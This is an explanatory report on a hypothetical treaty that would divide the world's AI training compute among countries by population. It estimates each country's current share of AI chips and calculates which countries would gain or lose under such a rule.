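# Winners and losers if AI training compute were divided by population

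## What dividing AI training compute by population would mean

Dividing AI training compute by population is a hypothetical rule for sharing out the right to build AI. Governments would agree on a yearly limit on the computing power used worldwide to create AI models, and each country would receive a share of it in proportion to its population. The rule would upset present arrangements because the chips and the people are mostly in different places. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, but it has about 4.2 percent of the world's population. No government is known to have proposed such a division, but it draws on two ideas that each have their own literature: limiting compute to govern AI and dividing scarce resources equally per person.

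### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel, and these chips do parallel work far more efficiently than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips above a minimum performance, set just below that of the A100, the best chip that the American company Nvidia sold in 2021. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. For example, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

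Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the number of calculations in a training run and FLOPS for the rate at which hardware performs them. The population rule applies to FLOP.

Training creates or improves a model, while inference runs a finished model to answer requests or do work. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inference for many users still adds up to a lot of compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At the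 paper's figure of 2.5 billion queries a day for OpenAI, that is nearly 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

The rule would not cover any of that inference. A country that had used up its allocation for the year could keep running all its existing models on as many chips as it liked. But the same H100 can do both training and inference, so the rule would restrict only how chips are used, and inspectors would need to know what each large cluster was doing. The boundary may also become harder to draw, because, as Barnett notes, the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects present methods. Developers can already train one model on text or worked solutions generated by another, and a treaty would have to say whether generating that material counts as training.

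### The entitlement formula

A country's entitlement is the amount of training compute it may use in a year:

**entitlement = (national population ÷ world population) × global cap**

The global cap is the agreed ceiling on the world's training compute for that year. Suppose, for illustration, that governments set it at 10²⁸ FLOP. Each of the world's 8.3 billion people would then add about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to their country's entitlement, roughly fifty minutes of work for one H100. A country of ten million people would receive 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

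A country's share would not depend on its wealth, electricity supply, existing data centres or scientific talent. It would not depend on the size of the cap either, because if governments doubled the cap, every entitlement would double. In principle, governments could therefore debate how strict the cap should be separately from how to divide it. The obvious alternative is grandfathering, which allocates rights in proportion to what each party already uses or holds.

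The idea of equal shares per person comes from climate policy, where analysts use the same fraction to divide a limit on emissions. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) lists the method alongside grandfathering and mentions variants that use a population forecast or account for past use.

A treaty would also have to specify which country's entitlement a training run uses. The simplest rule would count the run against the country where the chips are located. An American company training a model in a data centre in India would then use part of India's entitlement, although most of the profit would probably go to the United States. Counting the run against the developer's home country would produce quite different winners.

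### From chips to an annual budget

Countries have chips, and the formula hands out FLOP, so a comparison needs a conversion. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In practice it does not sustain that speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. If 40 percent of the rated speed goes into useful work, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, then:

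**10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per H100 per year**

On this basis, the illustrative cap of 10²⁸ FLOP equals about 800,000 H100s training all year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each matched an H100 and did nothing but train, they would produce about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, or twenty-five times the cap. Actual training compute is well below that because many of the chips serve users.

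The conversion is accurate to within a factor of two or three. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. That implies 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, two and a half times the rate assumed above. Much of the gap is due to number format, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses a third format, defining a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. The difference would matter in a negotiation, because at the faster rate the cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would keep only about 320,000 H100s busy. A treaty that specified a number of FLOP but not the format would leave the size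 of everyone's entitlement open to dispute.

### Limits on single runs and a cap on the world total

Nearly all existing proposals to limit compute apply to one model at a time. They prohibit any training run above a set number of FLOP, and often require developers to get a licence or accept monitoring above a lower number. Miotti's "global compute cap" would bind developers everywhere but would not limit the sum of their training. The table gives the limits in five drafts, most of them as Koopmanschap and Barten compiled them, and the number of H100s that would reach the prohibited level in a year at the conversion rate above. Two of the drafts are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

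| Draft | Prohibited above (FLOP per run) | Licensed or monitored above | H100s reaching the prohibited level in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | about 80 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | about 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | about 800 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 80,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 80,000 |

Some existing models already exceed the strictest of these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times their limit for new training, though their draft would let people keep using current models. Governments also count compute per model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive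 order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

Some proposals would reserve the larger training runs for a common institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Bilge for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, with an unconditional ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Countries would share the laboratory, so there would be no national amounts to divide.

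None of the drafts in the table assigns national quotas, and a limit on single runs does not require them because it is the same for every country. Such a limit also doesn't restrict the number of runs. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a country with 80 H100s could complete one maximum-size run in a year, and a country with eight million could complete a hundred thousand. A large stock of chips would therefore keep most of its value for a country that wanted many medium-sized models. The population rule needs a limit on the total compute used across all runs, because it divides that total into national shares.

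A global cap would still allow very large training runs. Under a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, a country with a sixth of the world's people could lawfully use its whole entitlement, about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, to train a single model, which would exceed every prohibition threshold in the table. The drafts limit individual runs because of what one very capable system might do, and a government with the same concern would want a run limit as well as the cap. A country of ten million, by contrast, would be entitled to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could not train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in one year unless it pooled its entitlement with others or bought more.

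Enforcement would also differ. Under a run limit, inspectors can largely ignore small clusters, and Scher and colleagues require no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. A global cap has to count small runs too, because they draw on the same budget as large ones. A reporting threshold would remove most of the paperwork, but it would also give developers a reason to split up their work. Hidden sites would be harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year, slightly more than the entire legal entitlement of a country of ten million in the example above.

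With either type of limit, the same number of FLOP produces more capability as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the threefold rate, after three years an unchanged entitlement would be enough to train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Progress might slow under a cap, since research into better methods uses compute, but nobody has measured by how much. Because methods improve, Scher and colleagues pair their limit with restrictions on research, and the drafts generally allow for revisions to their numbers. Governments would probably have to renegotiate the cap often.

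### The nearest published proposals

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a global cap on training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits, in units of compute, and could trade them. Independent evaluations would determine a risk multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards needed fewer permits for the same run. For example, with an invented multiplier of one half, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If most developers earned low multipliers, the physical amount of training could therefore exceed the nominal cap. Christoph wants part of the revenue from permit auctions to pay for audit capacity and evaluation infrastructure in countries that lack them. Poorer countries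 would thus get money and expertise, but no compute entitlement of their own.

Bornstein and Bedi also propose tradable allowances, but to reward efficiency and reduce emissions. Their allowances cover only inference, because they think a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A governing body would give the allowances free of charge to companies above a certain size. It could set the amounts by grandfathering, which multiplies each company's past use by a factor below one. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, which multiplies a company's current output by an efficiency standard and adjusts for special cases. Larger companies would receive more, and they argue that this is fair because equal allowances would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn some of them away. Under a division by population, a country would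 not receive more because its companies were larger. Bornstein and Bedi also worry that companies would move abroad to escape the cost of allowances. Under a worldwide cap divided by population, companies might move to countries with unused entitlement, and supporters of the rule might welcome that.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, does set national quantities. In it, the United States and China agree on a common ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The participating countries also cap their production of robots and compute. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times the present world stock of AI chips if each of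 those chips is counted as an H100. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how governments in the scenario auction permits under the caps and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Citizens therefore receive an income from compute, but population does not determine how much compute a country may have. The caps also apply to chips as they leave the factory, whether they are for training or inference.

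The US already limits China's chips, in a loose sense. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, US rules of January 2026 would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers buy. Washington chose that ratio as export policy.

Other authors support redistribution without offering a formula. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists redistributing AI development across and within countries as one possible use of compute policy. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) treats training compute as a commons, a resource that its users govern together, and favours a federation of public cooperatives, but does not specify how much compute each member should get.

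The only explicit mention of a per-person limit is in a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, in a passage mainly about robots. The reviewer sees no natural point at which China and the United States would agree on the size of their caps, and remarks in passing that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead, but does not recommend one. As of December 2026, no known treaty draft, government position or research paper proposes dividing training compute among countries by population.

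## Estimating how much AI compute each country holds

Whether a country gains or loses under the population formula depends on how much compute it already has. Governments don't publish full inventories of AI chips, and companies disclose only part of theirs, so researchers estimate national holdings indirectly. Some list the large clusters they can find, some track chips through customs data, and others add up what companies own or estimate the compute used to train known models. Estimates consistently put the United States far ahead, but they vary more for China, and there is little evidence for most other countries.

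### The world total and its growth

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2023 or 2024 for the others. The total is a little too low because it leaves out smaller designers and older chips. But the number of chips running could be lower than the number sold, because some delivered chips are still waiting to be installed and owners have probably switched off some of the old ones.

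Any estimate of AI compute goes out of date within months. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the global total at just over 15 million H100 equivalents, which needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice New York City's demand. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the increase over one year at 2.6-fold. Sales growth has slowed too. According to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold for 2023.

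If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, 20 million H100-equivalents in May would become about 35 million by the end of December. The total may be higher, because the May figure could well describe the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's work on smuggling treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at that date, which implies about 22 million. At the same growth rate, that would reach 57 million by the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. That would put the July total at 44 million, but this estimate isn't reliable because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

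Comparing compute with population requires only each country's share of the total, which changes much more slowly than the total. Where a number of chips is useful, 20 million is a reasonable total to assume.

### A census of known clusters

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and 2025. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI, and started up with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They found systems through web searches, company announcements and the Top500 list of supercomputers, then looked up each one's chips, owner and location. They calculated each system's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed per chip.

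The United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China 15 percent. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives nearly the same shares for May 2025. Former leaders in scientific supercomputing, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, had very small shares.

The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the distribution between countries is still broadly representative, which requires that they found a similar fraction of the clusters in each country. If they found Chinese clusters half as often as others, China's true share would be 26 percent and the American share 65 percent. If they found Chinese clusters twice as often, the shares would be 8 and 81 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures based on Epoch AI's data as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China reveals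 little about its computing infrastructure. The American data is incomplete too, because Google publishes hardly anything about where it has installed its own AI chips, called TPUs. The dataset therefore misses much of what may be one of the largest holdings in the world.

The 1 percent threshold also leads to an undercount of compute in countries with small clusters. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, which the American company xAI built with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed the performance of about 2,000 of those chips to qualify. A country with ten clusters of 1,000 H100s each would have appeared to have no AI compute.

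### Following chips through customs

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory, so researchers can use trade statistics to track where the chips go next, even if the buyer never announces a data centre. Epoch AI published estimates based on this method in October 2026 and included the chips that China makes for itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

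The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States obtained 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent by number but 10 percent by performance, so the average chip in China must be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that counted chips instead of FLOP would put China's share almost twice as high.

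Customs data cover much more of the world's compute than the census does, and they are probably the best single basis for estimating national shares. Their main weakness is that a shipment's recorded destination may not be its last stop. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would count about $3 billion of servers in Malaysia that China recorded as imports.

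Hong Kong raises a different problem, because it belongs to China but is a separate customs territory. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage there in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same rated speed, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of a world total of 20 million. Whether these unused chips count as a Chinese holding depends on how a treaty defines one.

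ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has separately estimated China's total in two ways. One adds up the chips China could have obtained, and the other adds up the compute that Chinese users and developers seem to need. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that both approaches give 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be 12 to 14 percent of 20 million. Their agreement provides only limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses how variable the supply estimate is, and the newsletter also warns that demand estimates always omit some category of use.

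China's chips may also perform below their ratings in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, but this comparison used rated speed. If Huawei's chips do less useful work for the same rating, China's effective share is below 10 percent.

### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have brought in large numbers anyway. Smuggled chips may make up a third of all the compute in China, so any estimate of China's total depends heavily on how many were smuggled.

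Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute has been diverted to China from both ends of the trade. For the supply end, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of these. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth 2.5 billion dollars, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that tens of thousands of chips are missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations haven't been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many other shipments must have escaped notice. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, and scaled the total up to a median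 estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the resale end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Both inputs are very uncertain, so for 2024 it used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 was lower but well inside that range. The Epoch AI and ChinaTalk figures aren't independent, since both build on an earlier model of the resale market from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

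Epoch AI puts the alleged 300,000 at roughly a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5.5 percent of the world total of 22 million. Including smuggled compute raises China's share to 7 percent under the low estimate, 8.5 percent under the median and 13 percent under the high one. Smuggling could therefore have more than doubled China's holding, but even under the high estimate China would have less than a fifth of the American total.

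Smuggled chips also have to be subtracted from another country's figure. The correction would be small for the United States but could be large for a transit country. The chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed alone amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5 percent of the world total and possibly a substantial part of Malaysia's apparent holding.

### What companies own

Researchers can use companies' financial disclosures to count chips by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* attributes about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80 percent, to the main cloud providers headquartered in the United States.

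These figures come partly from third-party analysts and are less reliable for the years before 2023. Epoch AI converts between chips using each chip's highest rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which doesn't match performance on every task. But the ownership data don't have the census's main problem, because a company's purchases appear in its accounts even if nobody knows where the chips are.

If American companies own 80 percent of the world's compute but only 72 percent is in the United States, they must keep at least 8 percent in other countries. That is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not much less than the customs estimate for compute inside China. The subtraction is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, but it suggests how much compute would be counted toward a different country if a treaty assigned chips to their owner's home country.

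Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use for training and inference. They rent them, often from one of the five companies above.

### The compute behind known models

A cap on training would ideally be based on how much training compute each country uses. The only direct way to measure this is to estimate the FLOP used to train each notable model and credit them to its developer's country. A common rule of thumb is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Where developers don't publish these numbers, analysts can multiply the speed of the cluster by the length of the training run.

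Companies rarely disclose either for their best models, so the largest entries are the least certain. A more serious limitation is that the method captures only the final run for each published model. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and unreleased models, and a cap would presumably cover all of that. Inferring China's holding from its published models would therefore give a figure that is far too small. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have needed around 300 H100s for a year at the conversion rate given earlier, and China's 2.5 million H100-equivalents could repeat that run about 8,000 times a year.

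Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a newer dataset that may help. The dataset estimates the total compute each leading developer uses, including rented chips, but it combines research, training and inference. For now, the share of chips located in a country is a better guide to its share of training compute than the known models are, provided that countries devote similar fractions of their chips to training.

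### Location, ownership and use

If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the census and the customs data place the compute in Malaysia, the ownership data place it in the United States, and a count by developer places it in China. All three placements are valid. Such arrangements are common enough that *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

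The largest example could soon be a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, included in Epoch AI's list of clusters, that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with several American companies. One section, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the full campus would have 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, as much as the whole world had in early 2026. Counting compute by location would assign all of it to the United Arab Emirates, although American companies would be among the main users.

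*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the activities of firms headquartered in a country from activities on its territory, and notes that neither alone establishes government control. By its count, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, and its own companies hold one. Malaysia's government can inspect and tax a foreign-owned data centre on its territory, and might be able to shut it down, but it can't necessarily decide what the owner trains there.

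Use is the hardest of the three to measure. It is also the quickest to change, because a new rental contract can transfer the use of compute from one country to another without moving any chips. In November 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers as new US chip rules took effect.

The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, but mainly concludes that nobody knows. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a much narrower estimate from the *South China Morning Post* of about 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the world total is 20 million, adding 1 million would raise China's share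 from 10 percent by location to 15 percent by use. Adding 9 million would raise it to 55 percent, which is very hard to believe but shows how little the cloud providers have disclosed.

Assigning compute to countries by location has a practical advantage for a treaty, since inspectors can visit a building and count what is in it. Location is also the only basis on which usable estimates exist for both large countries.

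### Smaller holders

Countries other than the United States and China hold 18 percent of the world's compute according to the customs data, and 10 percent according to the census. Out of a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is between 2 and 3.6 million. The European Union, Japan, India, the Gulf, Southeast Asia, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and many others share this amount. Their individual shares are much less certain than the American and Chinese shares, but the combined amount limits how large each can be.

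There is some direct evidence of Malaysia's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* quotes reporting that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 of its chips at Megaspeed's sites. If all the sites were in Malaysia, this one company would give the country between 86,000 and 215,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chip models, or 0.4 to 1 percent of the world total. Singapore's compute is easy to overestimate because companies like Megaspeed have their headquarters there but their chips elsewhere.

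The largest published figures for the Gulf and India are for planned capacity. The first phase of a project by the Saudi company Humain would have 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or 0.2 percent of the current world total. Reliance Industries plans a data centre at Jamnagar in western India that Epoch AI roughly estimates at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That is more than 5 percent of today's total, but would be about 1 percent by the time the data centre opened if world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

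The European Union probably has the largest part of the remainder because it combines several big economies, though Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany and France as marginal. The evidence is weakest for Sub-Saharan Africa, because its clusters may well be too small for the census and none of the national shares above covers the region separately. It almost certainly holds well under 1 percent.

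The table gives holdings by location. The American and Chinese ranges come from the estimates above. The other ranges are working assumptions, chosen to fit within the remainder and to agree with the little direct evidence available. The actual holdings can't all be at the top of their ranges, or all at the bottom.

| Country or region | Share of world AI compute | H100-equivalents, on a total of 20 million | Evidence |
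|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70–78% (best estimate 72%) | 14–15.6 million | Good: census and customs data agree closely |
| China | 7–15% (best estimate 10%) | 1.4–3 million | Fair: smuggling and secrecy widen the range |
| European Union | 3–6% | 600,000–1.2 million | Weak: assumption within the remainder |
| Japan | 1–3% | 200,000–600,000 | Weak: marginal in the census |
| Gulf states | 0.5–3% | 100,000–600,000 | Weak: most published figures are plans |
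| Malaysia | 0.5–3% | 100,000–600,000 | Weak: one large operator, and chips in transit |
| Singapore | 0.3–1.5% | 60,000–300,000 | Weak: headquarters obscure location |
| India | 0.3–1.5% | 60,000–300,000 | Weak: the largest published figure is a plan |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | under 0.3% | under 60,000 | Very weak: no regional estimate |
| All other countries | 3–8% | 600,000–1.6 million | Weak: assumption within the remainder |

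## Calculating each country's gain or loss

A country gains from the population rule if its share of the world's people is larger than its share of the world's AI compute. The United States, with 72 percent of the compute and 4.2 percent of the people, would lose 68 percentage points. China would gain about 7, and India and sub-Saharan Africa would each gain more than 15 percentage points. The amount of training a country could still do also depends on the cap, and a strict cap would force cuts even on some countries whose share goes up.

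### Population shares

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which has the latest official figures, puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. Worldometer's country projections for 2026 put India at 1.48 billion people (17.8 percent of the world total of 8.3 billion), China at 1.41 billion (17.0 percent) and the United States at 349 million (4.2 percent).

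Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.3 billion people, or 15.7 percent of the world's population. That excludes Sudan, which the UN places in northern Africa. Including it would add a little over half a percentage point. The European Union has about 450 million people, or 5.4 percent.

These shares are much more reliable than the estimates of compute. A 10 percent error in the UN's estimate of Nigeria's population would change Nigeria's entitlement by 0.3 percentage points, whereas estimates of China's share of compute span 8 points.

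A treaty would have to specify whether entitlements change as populations change. Worldometer projects that China's share of world population will fall to 13.0 percent by 2050, while Nigeria's will rise from 2.9 to 3.7 percent and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's from 1.4 to 2.3 percent. India and the United States would each lose less than half a percentage point. China would therefore prefer a fixed base year, and most African governments would want regular updates. If China's share fell steadily, it would lose less than one percentage point in five years, so the choice would matter little at first.

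### Winners and losers at the present world total

A global cap equal to all the training the world's current 20 million H100-equivalents could do, if used for nothing else, would be about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. If that were divided by population, the United States would go from 14.4 million H100-equivalents to 840,000, and China from about 2 million to 3.4 million. India, which has at most 300,000, would be entitled to nearly 3.6 million.

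This cap is higher than the compute used for training, because many of the chips run models for users instead of training them. The comparison of shares still holds if every country uses the same fraction of its chips for training.

| Country or region | Share of compute | Share of population | Gain or loss, in points | Entitlement in H100-equivalents | Compute share ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
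| United States | 72% (70–78%) | 4.2% | −68 (−66 to −74) | 840,000 | 17 |
| China | 10% (7–15%) | 17.0% | +7 (+2 to +10) | 3.4 million | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) |
| India | 0.3–1.5% | 17.8% | +16 to +17 | 3.6 million | 0.02–0.08 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | under 0.3% | 15.7% | more than +15 | 3.1 million | under 0.02 |
| Nigeria | under 0.05% | 2.9% | +2.9 | 580,000 | under 0.02 |
| European Union | 3–6% | 5.4% | −0.6 to +2.4 | 1.1 million | 0.6–1.1 |
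| Japan | 1–3% | 1.5% | −1.5 to +0.5 | 290,000 | 0.7–2 |
| Brazil | 0.2–1% | 2.6% | +1.6 to +2.4 | 510,000 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Indonesia | 0.1–0.7% | 3.5% | +2.8 to +3.4 | 690,000 | 0.03–0.2 |
| Malaysia | 0.5–3% | 0.44% | −2.6 to −0.1 | 88,000 | 1.1–7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.3–2.5% | 0.14% | −2.4 to −0.2 | 28,000 | 2–18 |
| Singapore | 0.3–1.5% | 0.07% | −1.4 to −0.2 | 14,000 | 4–21 |

As before, a country's holdings are the compute located there, and only the American and Chinese ranges are based on published national estimates. The new ranges for Nigeria, Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE are assumptions that fit within the totals for their regions.

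The 68 percentage points that the United States loses would go to other countries. India would receive about 17 of them, sub-Saharan Africa 15 or 16, and China 7. The remaining 28 would go to the rest of the world, mostly to populous countries with few AI chips. Pakistan and Bangladesh together have 5.3 percent of the world's people, so their combined share of compute would almost match the European Union's.

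Comparing each country's compute per person with the world average gives the same winners and losers. The world has one H100-equivalent for every 415 people. The United States has one for every 24 people, so it would lose share, while China has one for about every 700 and would gain.

Some American companies and sites have computing power comparable to the whole American entitlement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twice what the entire country would be allowed. OpenAI uses part of that to serve about a billion users, which the rule would permit, but if half went to research and training, OpenAI alone would use up the American entitlement. Epoch AI also estimates that a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

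### Whether China would really gain

China would gain even though it has the world's second-largest stock of AI chips, because its 17 percent share of the world's population is larger than its share of compute.

All the main estimates by location are below that level. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a count of 482 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset, gives China 10.8 percent and the United States 77.6 percent. Smuggling doesn't change the result, since even Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggled chips implies a Chinese share of about 13 percent.

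A smaller error in the census of clusters would erase China's gain. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15 percent, but if they found Chinese clusters only 86 percent as often as clusters elsewhere, the true share would be 17 percent, equal to its entitlement. Such a difference in detection is quite plausible, but the more reliable customs data put China 7 percentage points below its entitlement.

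China's gain also depends on whether the treaty counts chips or computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's chips, so it would lose one percentage point if the treaty counted chips. China's share is higher by that count because of less powerful chips like the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2024 include about 960,000 H20s, which together had the rated computing power of 144,000 H100s.

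Counting compute by user could also reverse China's result. China has 2 million H100-equivalents at home and an entitlement of 3.4 million, so it would lose if its companies rented more than 1.4 million abroad. The *South China Morning Post*'s estimate for 2026 is about 1 million, but the published range extends to 9 million. China therefore has good reason to want a treaty that counts FLOP by location.

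### Europe, Japan and the small hosts

The European Union's share of compute would probably change little. Its entitlement of 5.4 percent is near the top of the range for its current share, so it is more likely to gain modestly than to lose. Japan could gain or lose, and better data on its data centres would show which.

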